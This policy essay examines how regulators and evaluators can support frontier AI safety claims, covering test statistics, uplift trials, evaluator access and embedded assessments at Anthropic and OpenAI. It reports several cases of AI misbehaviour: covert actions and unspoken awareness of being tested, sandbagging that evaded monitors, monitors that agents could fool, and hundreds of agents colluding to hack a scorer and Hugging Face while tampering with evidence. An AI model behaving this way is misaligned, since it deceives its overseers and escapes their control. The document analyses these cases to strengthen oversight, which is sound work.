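A Λ of 1 means that the test provided no evidence, and a smaller Λ is more reassuring. For a test with 520 prompts, the size of a widely used public set called AdvBench, Λ is 0.07 if a dangerous model fails 1% of the time. That would lower an initial 50% chance of danger to about 7%. If a dangerous model fails only 0.1% of the time, Λ is 0.77 and the chance falls only to 44%.

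Turning the formula around gives the number of trials needed to reach a required Λ, written τ:

*n* ≈ −ln τ / [*p*(1 − *r*)]

To cut the odds tenfold, an evaluator needs 458 clean trials if the dangerous rate is 1%, but 46,049 if it is 0.01%. Kaur's two theorems follow from this. For any limit on how many trials are feasible, there is a boundary rate above which a clean test of feasible size can meet the evidentiary standard and below which none can, however varied the prompts are. If at most 100,000 trials are feasible and the standard requires only that the odds halve, the boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000.

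Kaur then compared eight public test suites with these requirements. Seven have the 299 prompts needed to support a claim of a failure rate below 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed for one below 0.1%. Kaur used the suites' actual sizes but assumed the failure rates, so the comparison doesn't rank the suites by quality. It suggests that people who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether are wrong about common failures, and that companies claim too much when they cite them as evidence about rare catastrophes.

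Kaur's most surprising result is that a clean record can be stronger evidence than an observed failure. This happens when the dangerous rate is above roughly

*p* = ln(1/*r*) / [2*n*(1 − *r*)]

which is 0.13% for 520 trials. The table shows how far each result should shift the odds.

| Dangerous rate (acceptable is half) | No failures in 520 trials | One failure in 520 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 times towards acceptable | 7 times towards acceptable |
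| 0.2% | 1.7 times towards acceptable | 1.2 times towards dangerous |
| 0.1% | 1.3 times towards acceptable | 1.5 times towards dangerous |
| 0.01% | 1.03 times towards acceptable | 1.9 times towards dangerous |

In the top row, a single failure counts in the model's favour, because a model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 trials. The dangerous rate has to be between about 0.13% and 0.27% for a failure to be evidence of danger and for a clean record to outweigh it. Companies shouldn't use the top row to argue that many clean tests cancel out a failure.

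Whether the model can produce the harmful output at all is a separate question. One reproducible failure nearly settles it, while no number of clean trials comes close. This is often the question that matters for the gravest harms, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

By the same mathematics, skilled attackers can be much more informative than long lists of prompts. Suppose a red team breaks 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds of danger fall by a factor of nine. An evaluator would need about 4,400 ordinary prompts to match that when the dangerous rate is 0.1%. But if the team also breaks 85% of acceptable models, its failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. These percentages are illustrative, and using the method requires knowing the real ones. Kaur recommends first testing the red team on a model known to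 have the dangerous ability, and says that companies almost never report how often their testers succeed in such tests.

### Finding no difference

Trials with human participants raise a similar difficulty. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial found no significant difference between novices with AI and novices without it, but this does not show that the AI had no effect.

In a careful trial, Hong and colleagues assigned participants at random and did not tell the staff who assessed the results which participants had used AI. Participants worked through up to 39 four-hour sessions without instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The researchers assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. With about 75 people per group, the trial would then have had a 90% chance of detecting a difference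 that large (its statistical power).

Far fewer people finished, only nine. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

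Hong and colleagues designed a superiority trial, which asks whether AI makes people more successful. When such a trial finds nothing, the question stays open. To show that AI makes no important difference, an evaluator needs an equivalence margin, which is the largest effect that would still be acceptable. The finding of "no material help" then requires the whole plausible range to fall within the margin. Since only an increase in danger matters here, the evaluator can check just the upper end. (Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test.)

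The trial shows that the models were safe if the margin is a tripling, but not if it is a doubling, because 2.62 is between 2 and 3. The margin should come from the claim. In the worked example of the novice claim, people with only the internet cause 10 expected deaths a year and the limit allows the model to add 20, so novices' success could triple. A stricter limit would need a smaller margin. Whatever the margin, someone still has to argue that success at a real attack rises in proportion to success at laboratory tasks.

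Ruling out a doubling would take a much larger trial. By a standard approximation, if 6% of people succeed without AI and the AI has no effect, a trial would need about 560 people per group to have a 90% chance of ruling out a doubling. That is seven times the size of the real trial, which already took eight weeks in a staffed laboratory. If the task were easy enough for 40% of people to finish without AI, about 55 per group would be enough. It is therefore usually better to choose an easier task than to recruit hundreds more people for one that almost everyone fails, provided the easier task is still relevant to the attack. The trial of Beam also used too hard a task, since nearly everyone scored zero.

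### Which mistake is worse

A test can lead a regulator to approve a dangerous model or to block a safe one. With a fixed number of trials, making either mistake less likely makes the other more likely.

Suppose the limit is a 1% failure rate and a model must pass 299 trials without a failure. A model exactly at the limit has a 5% chance (α) of passing. But a model ten times safer, with a failure rate of 0.1%, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once and being blocked. If the regulator instead required 473 trials and allowed one failure, the model at the limit would still have a 5% chance of passing, but the safer model's chance of being blocked would fall to 8%. Companies that find the rule too strict might therefore do better to offer more trials than to ask for a higher α.

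There is nothing special about 5%. It is a convention, and a sensible figure depends on what each mistake costs. Kaur derives the required shift in the odds as

τ = 1 / (*L* × *O*)

where *L* is the cost of wrongly approving a model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying one, and *O* is the odds that the model is dangerous before testing. If wrongly approving is 100 times worse and the odds are even, τ is 0.01. The evaluator then needs 915 clean trials for a dangerous rate of 1%, or 92,097 for a rate of 0.01%.

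The formula's weak point is *O*, the odds of danger before any testing. If the company persuades the regulator that these odds are only one to 100, τ becomes 1 and the formula requires no testing. An argument about the starting odds can therefore replace tens of thousands of clean trials. A rule that used this formula would have to fix the starting odds, or at least specify who sets them, and the company seeking approval is a poor choice.

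The burden of proof serves a similar purpose without requiring anyone to state a probability, since it determines who loses when a trial like Hong and colleagues' is inconclusive. It makes sense to have the developer resolve such a case before release, because it controls the model, it can pay for more tests, and its mistakes may be irreversible, especially if it publishes the weights. If a regulator later seeks a fine, it is fairer to make the regulator prove the breach.

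The strongest argument against putting the burden of proof on the developer is that sometimes nobody could meet it. If the relevant failure rate is below Kaur's boundary, requiring enough trials without a failure amounts to a ban. Some people would welcome a ban, but a legislature should choose it openly. If it doesn't want a ban, the rule needs to let the developer meet the burden in other ways, such as adding safeguards or limiting who can use the model.

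### Fixing the rule first

All these calculations assume that nobody chose the test, the margin or the stopping point after seeing the results. Suppose a company runs 299 trials, finds a failure, makes a change that doesn't help, and starts again. If the true failure rate is 1%, each round of 299 trials has about a 5% chance of producing no failures. Over ten rounds, the chance of at least one round with no failures is about 40%, and the company could report only that round.

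Someone could cite Hong and colleagues' results either to reassure or to raise the alarm. The AI group did slightly worse on the core tasks, but among people who attended regularly, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference. The researchers had registered the core tasks as their main outcome in advance, so readers know which result counts most. They made changes later, including lowering the threshold for success at producing a virus, but they did so before learning who had been in which group.

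A developer should still be able to fix what it finds and keep testing. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for this. The method sets aside failures that testers have already seen, which the developer can fix or plan for, and puts an upper bound on the chance that the next session produces a new kind of failure. This is similar to estimating the chance that the next animal seen in a forest belongs to an unrecorded species. The bound is valid however often the developer checks it, so testing can stop as soon as the bound falls below a limit set in advance.

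Registering a rule in advance takes little effort, even if the details have to stay secret. But when companies report that red teams found that a model's help with weapons did not exceed some threshold, they almost never publish the test protocol or the reason for the threshold, according to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026). Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the company chose the threshold before or after it saw the score.

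### Harms without precedent

Some claims cannot be supported by any of these methods. To support "less than a one-in-ten-million chance of catastrophe each year" by the rule of three, an evaluator would need about 30 million years without a catastrophe. There is no record of AI-assisted pandemics to estimate a rate from, and estimates of how many people would attempt an attack rest mostly on expert judgement.

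Breaking the catastrophe into steps helps only if the steps are independent. Suppose an attacker faces two obstacles and has a one in 100 chance of getting past each. The chance of getting past both is one in 10,000 if the obstacles are unrelated, but one in 100 if the same trick defeats both. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use a similar example to show why their guarantee fails when attempts share a hidden cause. A shared cause is quite likely with AI safeguards, since one published way past a filter can work for everybody who reads it.

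Li and colleagues' method can't remove the problem either. Their guarantee assumes that someone can recognise a failure when they see it, and that the evaluator knows how the tested tasks differ from those people will bring after release. They also note that no useful bound exists without data, because there could always be very many failures, each too rare to have shown up yet.

For harms below the boundary, Kaur recommends that companies admit that clean tests can't certify the model and name the other evidence they rely on. That is good advice, but Kaur works out the mathematics only for tests and leaves open how much weight to give an expert's opinion or a study of the model's internals. Two competent experts might accept every test result and still disagree about the annual risk of catastrophe, with one putting it at one in 1,000 and the other at one in a million. More clean trials of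 the same kind are unlikely to bring their estimates much closer, so the rule has to specify whose estimate counts and what happens when experts disagree.

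## What evaluators must be able to see

Experts sometimes disagree because they have had different access to the same model. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that in one set of tests, OpenAI's model o3 took covert actions, secretly doing something it wasn't supposed to do, 13.2% of the time. When Apollo Research and OpenAI removed the passages of the model's written reasoning in which it speculated that it was being tested, the rate rose to 24.2%. In a separate experiment, adding such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

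If a standard allowed a rate of at most 20%, o3 would pass when the evaluator could only send it tasks and read its answers, but fail when the evaluator could also edit its reasoning. Running a hundred times as many tasks would only give the first evaluator a more precise measure of how o3 behaves when its reasoning can include the suspicion that it is being tested.

### Four levels of access

| What the evaluator can use | A claim it can support | A claim it can't support |
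|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The product refused these requests | The model lacks the knowledge to help |
| A version without safeguards, with its reasoning visible | The model fails this task even with nothing holding it back | It behaves the same way outside a test |
| Internal workings and training records | The model's good behaviour doesn't depend on suspecting a test | The company would notice if it misbehaved |
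| Live systems, staff and documents | The company's monitors cover its own AI agents | The monitors will still cover them after the next change |

Evaluators don't need the deepest access for every claim. One claim in the safety case about novices is that getting past the safeguards would take about 40 weeks. Testers can attack the safeguards through the public interface, since that is all a novice would have, and any success proves that the safeguards can fail. The interface is much worse for showing what a model can't do, because the evaluator can't tell whether a model that gives a useless answer lacks the knowledge, deliberately withheld it, or produced a better answer that a filter removed.

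Giving evaluators a version of the model without safeguards removes much of that doubt. Evaluators also need the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR study in which access to an agent's reasoning raised monitors' average catch rate from 52% to 80%.

Training records show how a model came to behave as it does. Charnock and colleagues report that while OpenAI was training o3 to be more capable, the share of cases in which the model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. An evaluator who received only the finished model would miss that trend. A bad tendency can also grow during training and then become hard to detect, because the model has learned to describe its plans in innocent-sounding terms.

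Tests of a model can't show what its developer does. The novice safety case also includes the claim that the company will notice weakened safeguards and fix them within a month. To check this, an evaluator needs to see the alerts and talk to the people who handle them. Written procedures aren't enough, and the developers' own Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that documents describe how systems are meant to work rather than how they operate.

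When evaluators get access also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the hack of Hugging Face happened during development, so tests of a final version shortly before release could not have caught it.

### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model with this ability may behave differently in the two settings. In the worst case, a model capable of deception behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test and badly once people rely on it.

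Reading a model's chain of thought reveals only some of its awareness of being tested. Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness in the internal activity of its model Mythos Preview in 6.5% of cases, whereas the model mentioned a possible test in only 0.8%. In a separate analysis, Anthropic used a method that translates internal activity into words and found signs of awareness 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned it. When Anthropic suppressed internal patterns linked to awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

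Apollo Research uses these results to argue for three changes:

- Outside evaluators should get, at a minimum, the raw chain of thought, versions with reduced safeguards, the relevant tools, the ability to train the model further, and its activations (the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer).
- If a company can suppress a model's awareness during its own safety tests, outside evaluators should get an equivalent tool.
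- Outside evaluators should have whatever access the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that they don't need it.

Apollo would benefit from wider access, but the measurements come from the developers or from joint work with them. Its advice that evaluators should always assume awareness is present and materially affects the results goes further than the evidence. In a test of what a model knows about virology, awareness matters only if the model deliberately answers badly. That is possible, since OpenAI found that its model Astra could underperform in ways that evaded monitors designed to catch this. But OpenAI had prompted Astra to do so, so the finding doesn't show that a model would choose to.

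The rule of equal access is probably the easiest to write into a standard, because the drafters don't have to list techniques that may be obsolete in a year. But a company could comply by testing its own models superficially, so the rule also needs a list of minimum access. Europe's Code of Practice already provides part of one. It says that a company's in-house evaluators need adequate access, including to the chain of thought and, where appropriate, activations. Apollo suggests that guidelines could specify what outside evaluators should get, which wouldn't require a new law.

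For claims about how a model tends to behave, a standard could require evaluators to report how often the model showed awareness of being tested, whether or not it said so, and to repeat the test with that awareness suppressed. The claim would have to hold on the worse of the two results. Suppressing one internal pattern might also disturb the model in other ways, so evaluators should compare the effect with that of an unrelated internal change of similar strength. If they can't get the access these checks require, they should claim only that the model behaved well in tests it may have recognised.

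### Weak elicitation

Evaluators can also miss a danger by not trying hard enough to find it. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. Less effort makes a model look safer, so a company that wants to release it has a reason to stop early.

Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it scores at least 50% on a set of laboratory problems. It scores 30% with a plain prompt, 42% with a search tool and several attempts, and 55% after a week of further training. An evaluator who stopped at either of the first two scores would report that the model was below the threshold. An evaluator who saw the score rise from 30% to 42% should suspect that it hasn't levelled off.

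A standard should require evaluators to report the score at each level of effort. It should also require them to make at least as much effort as the attacker considered in the safety claim could, which for an open-weight model includes further training. If the score is still rising when the evaluators run out of time, they should present it as a lower limit on the model's ability, not an upper one.

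### Three weeks at Anthropic

In an embedded assessment, outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. METR (2026) ran the first one at a frontier developer in March 2026, sending one staff member, David Rein, to Anthropic for three weeks. Companies increasingly use AI agents to write code and run experiments, and use other AI systems to monitor those agents for misbehaviour. Rein's job was to find weaknesses in part of Anthropic's monitoring and security. Anthropic gave him substantial access to its internal systems and made staff available to answer questions.

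Rein found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Some of the agents' activity escaped monitoring, and someone who knew how could easily fool the monitors. Anthropic fixed one gap within 24 hours. Rein suspected there were roughly 5 to 20 more basic flaws. He expected the monitoring to catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model within days or weeks, but thought the chance of catching any particular attack was much lower.

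METR nevertheless concluded that none of the vulnerabilities severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published report on sabotage risk from Opus 4.6. One reason was that the agents were bad at this kind of attack. Rein gave them 32 ideas for getting around Anthropic's controls, half good and half bad, and asked which were which. The best model got 59% right, which is hard to distinguish from guessing with so few ideas. A human researcher got about 90% on a sample of 12.

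The agents' poor performance is less reassuring than it sounds, because they usually didn't know how the monitoring worked. Rein wrote that much of his confidence relied on "security by obscurity". He would expect a misaligned agent to get away with serious attacks if agents could always see the whole system or had trained on its code. So a report based on his work should list either change as a condition that would invalidate its conclusion. Someone who tested Opus 4.6 through the public interface would not have known to include this.

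The exercise was limited to one person examining a subset of the systems, and according to Charnock and colleagues, METR's published account doesn't mention any test of what happens after a monitor raises an alert. Rein's 26-page report went to Anthropic, and some METR staff received a redacted version. METR published more of the findings in May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which combined them with tests of companies' internal models and other non-public information.

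### Six days at OpenAI

The second embedded assessment was an investigation of the Hugging Face hack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on site. They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test they were taking contributed to the hack.

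OpenAI planned a two-day visit at the end of July but invited the investigators back twice in August. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine researchers. On the first two visits, they worked from about 285 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit, OpenAI provided a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300.

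The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had posted over 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat the automated scorer. The attack seemed to grow out of an effort to learn how the scorer worked.

With better access, the investigators corrected at least one mistake. They had thought a recurring word in the messages was the name of a phase in the agents' project. On the third visit, they learned it was an agent's name, usually that of an agent that had organised much of the work.

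OpenAI chose the data, so the investigators tested whether it was complete. They took 100 random messages and searched their records for the agents that had written them. They estimated that the agents in their records were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, although many records lacked some of an agent's activity. This check takes little effort, and a standard could require it whenever a company selects the evidence. The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. In about 7% of the records, some entries didn't match what the agent had done, though all the cases the investigators found were small and obvious.

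The investigators couldn't examine the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it, and they couldn't directly access data on OpenAI's infrastructure. The agreed scope also excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the planned fixes would work. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own report covers events before and after the week the investigators studied. The investigators' report is good evidence of what the agents did that week, but the European Commission can't use it to determine whether OpenAI had properly assessed the risk of an escape.

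Three people couldn't read 1,300 records in six days, since many ran to millions of tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word). They had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) objects that OpenAI was the subject of the investigation and also supplied the tool and the funding for it.

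Wijk and colleagues found that the analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and often judged the agents they were studying too charitably. The researchers also couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them. A standard could reduce these risks by requiring people to read a random sample of the records in full and an unrelated model to check another sample. An open-weight model could run on the company's own computers, so the company wouldn't have to send the records elsewhere.

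### A second team at OpenAI

Another exercise at OpenAI overlapped with the investigation. From 21 July to 11 August, one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee tested the company's monitoring of its internal agents (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). The two testers had access to OpenAI's code, the monitors' configuration and internal documents, and interviewed about a dozen staff.

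METR found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's recent actions from being monitored. It also estimated that only 75% to 94% of the agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. OpenAI had earlier reported that monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic. The two figures may be based on different traffic or different periods, but an outsider with only OpenAI's figure would have had no reason to question it.

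OpenAI says it has since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood haven't verified this. OpenAI was also changing the monitoring system while the evaluators tested it, so the summary they published on 22 October described a version of it that was three months old.

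### A design for regular assessments

A paper led by the research organisation GovAI (Charnock et al.) sets out seven questions that a developer and its evaluators have to settle. It focuses on risks from a company's internal use of AI.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what agents can reach, and whether models behave as intended throughout training and use | All three, as a minimum |
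| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff and documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, until they finish, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do assessments happen? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | On a schedule until continuous access is feasible, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
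| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all four in advance |
| What becomes public? | Nothing, the fact of the assessment, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior safety employee, an oversight body such as the board, or the government | The senior employee, then the oversight body, and in time the government |

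The developer would also have to provide any further information that evaluators requested or give them a specific reason for refusing. A standard should add that if the developer withholds evidence that a claim depends on, the claim remains unproven, however good the reason.

There is a strong case for giving evaluators continuous access to systems that change every few weeks, such as monitoring. If they visit only occasionally and the developer decides when, it can invite them when it expects a good result. American regulators already keep at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant and a permanent presence at the largest banks. But those inspectors work for the government and have legal powers, whereas evaluators at an AI company need the company's permission to be there. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff for years may also become too sympathetic to them.

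Staffing is a more immediate limit. Placing three evaluators at each of the five to eight companies covered by California's law would take 15 to 24 people, and few organisations can supply anyone qualified. Continuous access should therefore start with monitoring and security. Evaluators don't need to be based permanently at the company to test whether a model can help a novice grow a virus.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising evaluations around the developer's own safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or falsify. This fits well with a safety case, but some claims are too broad to verify. In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo Research wants developers to be able to state that a model never attempted to subvert them during internal use. That would be hard to establish, since even a thousand records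 from a single week had gaps in the Hugging Face investigation. Evaluators could support a narrower claim, such as "We found no attempts in the 95% of activity that we could check."

### What developers worry about

Trade secrets are the most serious concern. An evaluator who works in a developer's office will overhear conversations and see unrelated work, and may leave knowing a useful training method. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have worried about evaluators taking such knowledge to rivals. Measures under discussion include having employees observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

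Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries manage similar risks with escorts, company-owned devices and waiting periods before an inspector can join a competitor. With a long enough waiting period, an evaluator could be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to join a rival immediately. That seems right. A ban on working at two companies at once would have greater drawbacks, because it would reduce the supply of evaluators and make it harder to compare companies. Having employees constantly observe evaluators also has a drawback, since staff may be less candid when a colleague is listening.

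Developers also have reason to worry about evaluators' security. METR's *Updates* disclose two incidents in 2026, one in which attackers stole a key to public models and another in which attackers probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. The incidents are a good argument for having evaluators work on site instead of sending sensitive material to their offices. In the monitoring exercise at OpenAI, the evaluators used company devices that never left the premises.

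Delay is a weaker objection for most of this work, because evaluators can examine monitoring or earlier versions of a model while training continues, so they needn't hold up a release. They do take up the time of engineers and security staff, and an unannounced visit could disrupt a large training run. But OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident also temporarily slowed model development and caused great cost and delays to its research.

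A company that gives evaluators access may also expose itself to lawsuits and bad publicity, while a competitor that refuses does not. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers must largely bear this risk, because an assessment that can't find anything embarrassing isn't worth much. But the risk is unfair to companies that volunteer, which is a good reason to require every company to give access by law.

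### Commitments since September

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting an outside team with "ongoing access", including desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised evaluators access similar to an employee's. Later that month, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes independent evaluation as one of its four measures but doesn't specify how that evaluation should work.

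Anthropic named Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. The details of evaluators' access and reporting were still under discussion in October, The Indian Express reported. OpenAI said that month it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). More than 200 researchers have signed a letter from evaluators that sets minimum conditions, including broad access and protection from retaliation.

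Employees may need that protection as well. OpenAI dismissed three of them in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, evaluators can't rely on interviews if staff think they could lose their jobs for answering candidly. A standard that counts interviews as evidence should protect the employees who are interviewed.

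## Who is qualified to evaluate

Access is of little use to an unskilled evaluator. David Rein found holes in Anthropic's monitoring, which was evidence that he was good at the job. If he had found none, readers would have had to guess whether the monitoring was strong or the evaluator was weak. A standard that accepts "no problems found" as evidence therefore needs a way to show that the evaluator would have found a problem if there had been one.

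### What the rules ask for

California, Illinois and the European Union have each adopted competence criteria for evaluators or ordered an agency to write them, but none requires an evaluator to pass a test.

California's SB 813 leaves most of the decision about who is qualified to the Government Operations Agency. An applicant for IVO status must submit its qualifications, its proposed benchmarks and methods, and documents that let the agency verify the application. When the agency writes its criteria, it must consider whether an IVO can assess a model's risks and identify suitable metrics and methods, and whether it employs or engages people with "sufficient technical expertise". SB 813 doesn't define "sufficient", so the agency could require a practical test or accept CVs alone.

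The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. These must account for, among other things, failures to follow appropriate standards, misrepresentations, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that raises reasonable doubt about the IVO's competence. The procedures should catch visible mistakes, but an evaluator that tries and fails to break weak safeguards has done nothing visibly wrong and could keep its designation for years.

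California's register of auditors opens in January 2029. After that, anyone must register before selling or conducting an audit of the controls that a company needs to comply with state AI law, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor who checks whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework would probably have to register, while someone who only tests models for dangerous abilities might not.

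To register under AB 1405, an auditor lists any certifications it holds, describes its services in up to 500 words, and files a procedure that names the standards it applies and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. These steps require only description, but AB 1405 also requires the people assigned to an audit to "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities" to perform it. This competence rule is well drafted because it applies to the whole team and to the particular job. However, the auditor decides whether its own team qualifies, and the agency may investigate once somebody reports a violation.

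An earlier version of the bill required the filed procedure to be detailed enough for a third party to assess whether the auditor followed best practice, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The enacted version has no such requirement, which makes the filed procedure less useful.

Illinois requires its auditors to have "demonstrated competence". The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, an earlier text than the signed act, says this includes experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Under a literal reading, an accounting firm could cite a consultant it once hired as evidence of its competence. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary of the signed act, describes the requirement as technical expertise. The developer chooses the auditor, and the act doesn't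 appoint anyone to approve the choice first.

Europe's Code of Practice is the most specific about evaluators' qualifications. Outside evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, and skill and experience in evaluating models. They must also have security protocols and agree to protect confidential information. For evaluation teams generally, the Code lists indicative qualifications: a PhD or equivalent experience, a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used, or three years' work in a relevant field. A virologist with a PhD may have no experience getting around a model's refusals, so the Code sensibly calls for teams that combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk.

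A company that signs the Code can go without outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as an earlier model that has already been through the process. It can also do so if it searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't appoint anyone adequately qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

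| Rule | Evidence of competence | Who judges it first |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Qualifications, proposed methods and staff expertise | The state agency |
| AB 1405 | A description of services and methods, and a duty to assign a capable team | The auditor |
| Illinois SB 315 | "Demonstrated competence", including technical expertise | The developer |
| EU Code of Practice | Expertise and experience, with example qualifications | The developer, subject to challenge by the AI Office |

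### The skills an evaluation needs

"Technical expertise" is too broad a term for this work. Checking the safety case about novices and biological weapons would take at least the following:

- biosecurity, to know which steps actually stop a novice
- trial design and statistics, to plan a human study and interpret an inconclusive result
- machine-learning engineering, to bring out the model's full ability and notice when a broken tool has lowered its score
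- red teaming, to attack the safeguards as a persistent novice would
- interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to check whether it behaves well only because it suspects a test
- cybersecurity, to judge whether someone could steal the weights or evade the monitoring
- auditing, to interview staff, sample records and doubt what the company says

A guide for new evaluators shows how little of this work a beginner can cover. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), covers only how to run existing tests that a computer grades. Even these require evaluators to define what they want to measure, find a benchmark that measures it, experiment with ways to bring out the ability, debug the code, and check the automatic grades against human ones. The guide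 doesn't cover building new tests, interpreting results, red teaming, expert assessment or human uplift studies, so an organisation could follow all of it and still be unable to run either of the 2025 studies of novices.

Few organisations have all these skills, partly because the people who have them work in different professions. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes one community that understands evidence, independence and professional scepticism, and another that understands how AI systems fail. (Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, has an interest in a market for both kinds of expertise.) A laboratory trial also requires a staffed laboratory, which software engineers won't have. Many of the best candidates already work for the developers, as a commentary in Fortune (2026) points out.

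*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a lead auditor who hires specialists and takes responsibility for the whole audit. Audits will probably be done this way for some years. But a lead auditor who knows no virology can't tell a good virologist's report from a bad one. *Frontier AI Auditing* also raises the possibility that the lead is a front for a subcontractor who does all the work. So a regulator should check the competence of whoever does each part of the audit, as well as that of the lead auditor.

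### How older professions handle it

Water laboratories, lift inspectors and accountants sell findings that their customers can't easily check. Their professions have developed several ways to show that the findings deserve trust.

Accreditation bodies accredit laboratories under ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard. Their assessors visit the laboratory, watch staff at work, and check that it has validated its methods and estimated the uncertainty of its measurements. The accreditation covers only a list of particular tests, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead in water can't claim that accreditation for an asbestos result. Accreditation for AI evaluators should be limited in the same way, because an organisation might be competent to run virology question sets but not to judge whether a company's monitoring works.

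The standard works well for lead testing because chemists have reference samples that contain a known amount of lead. Evaluators have no such reference for "material help to a novice", so an accredited AI laboratory could have calibrated procedures and excellent records and still run a test that doesn't predict anything about an attack.

ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection, which relies more on professional judgement. A boiler inspector, for example, has to decide whether a particular crack matters. Rein's three weeks at Anthropic were closer to inspection than to laboratory measurement, because he had to choose where to look and judge how serious each weakness was.

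ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, meaning an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling AI. It requires these bodies to use auditors with relevant knowledge of AI, so it is a reasonable starting point for Illinois's compliance audits. However, a certifier who is very good at examining procedures may not know how to bypass a safety filter.

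Other professions license individuals. Accountants, for example, take exams and gain supervised experience, and can lose their licence for bad work. AB 1405 relies heavily on this system by treating licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules as meeting its own conduct standards, including the rule about collective skills. This isn't a complete exemption, because their professional code requires competence, but the licensing exam tests accounting rather than the evaluation of AI.

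Accreditation and licences mostly check whether someone should be able to do the work. A proficiency test checks whether they can. An organiser sends many laboratories the same sample, knowing (or later establishing) the right answer, and often scores each result as

*z* = (*x* − *X*) / σ

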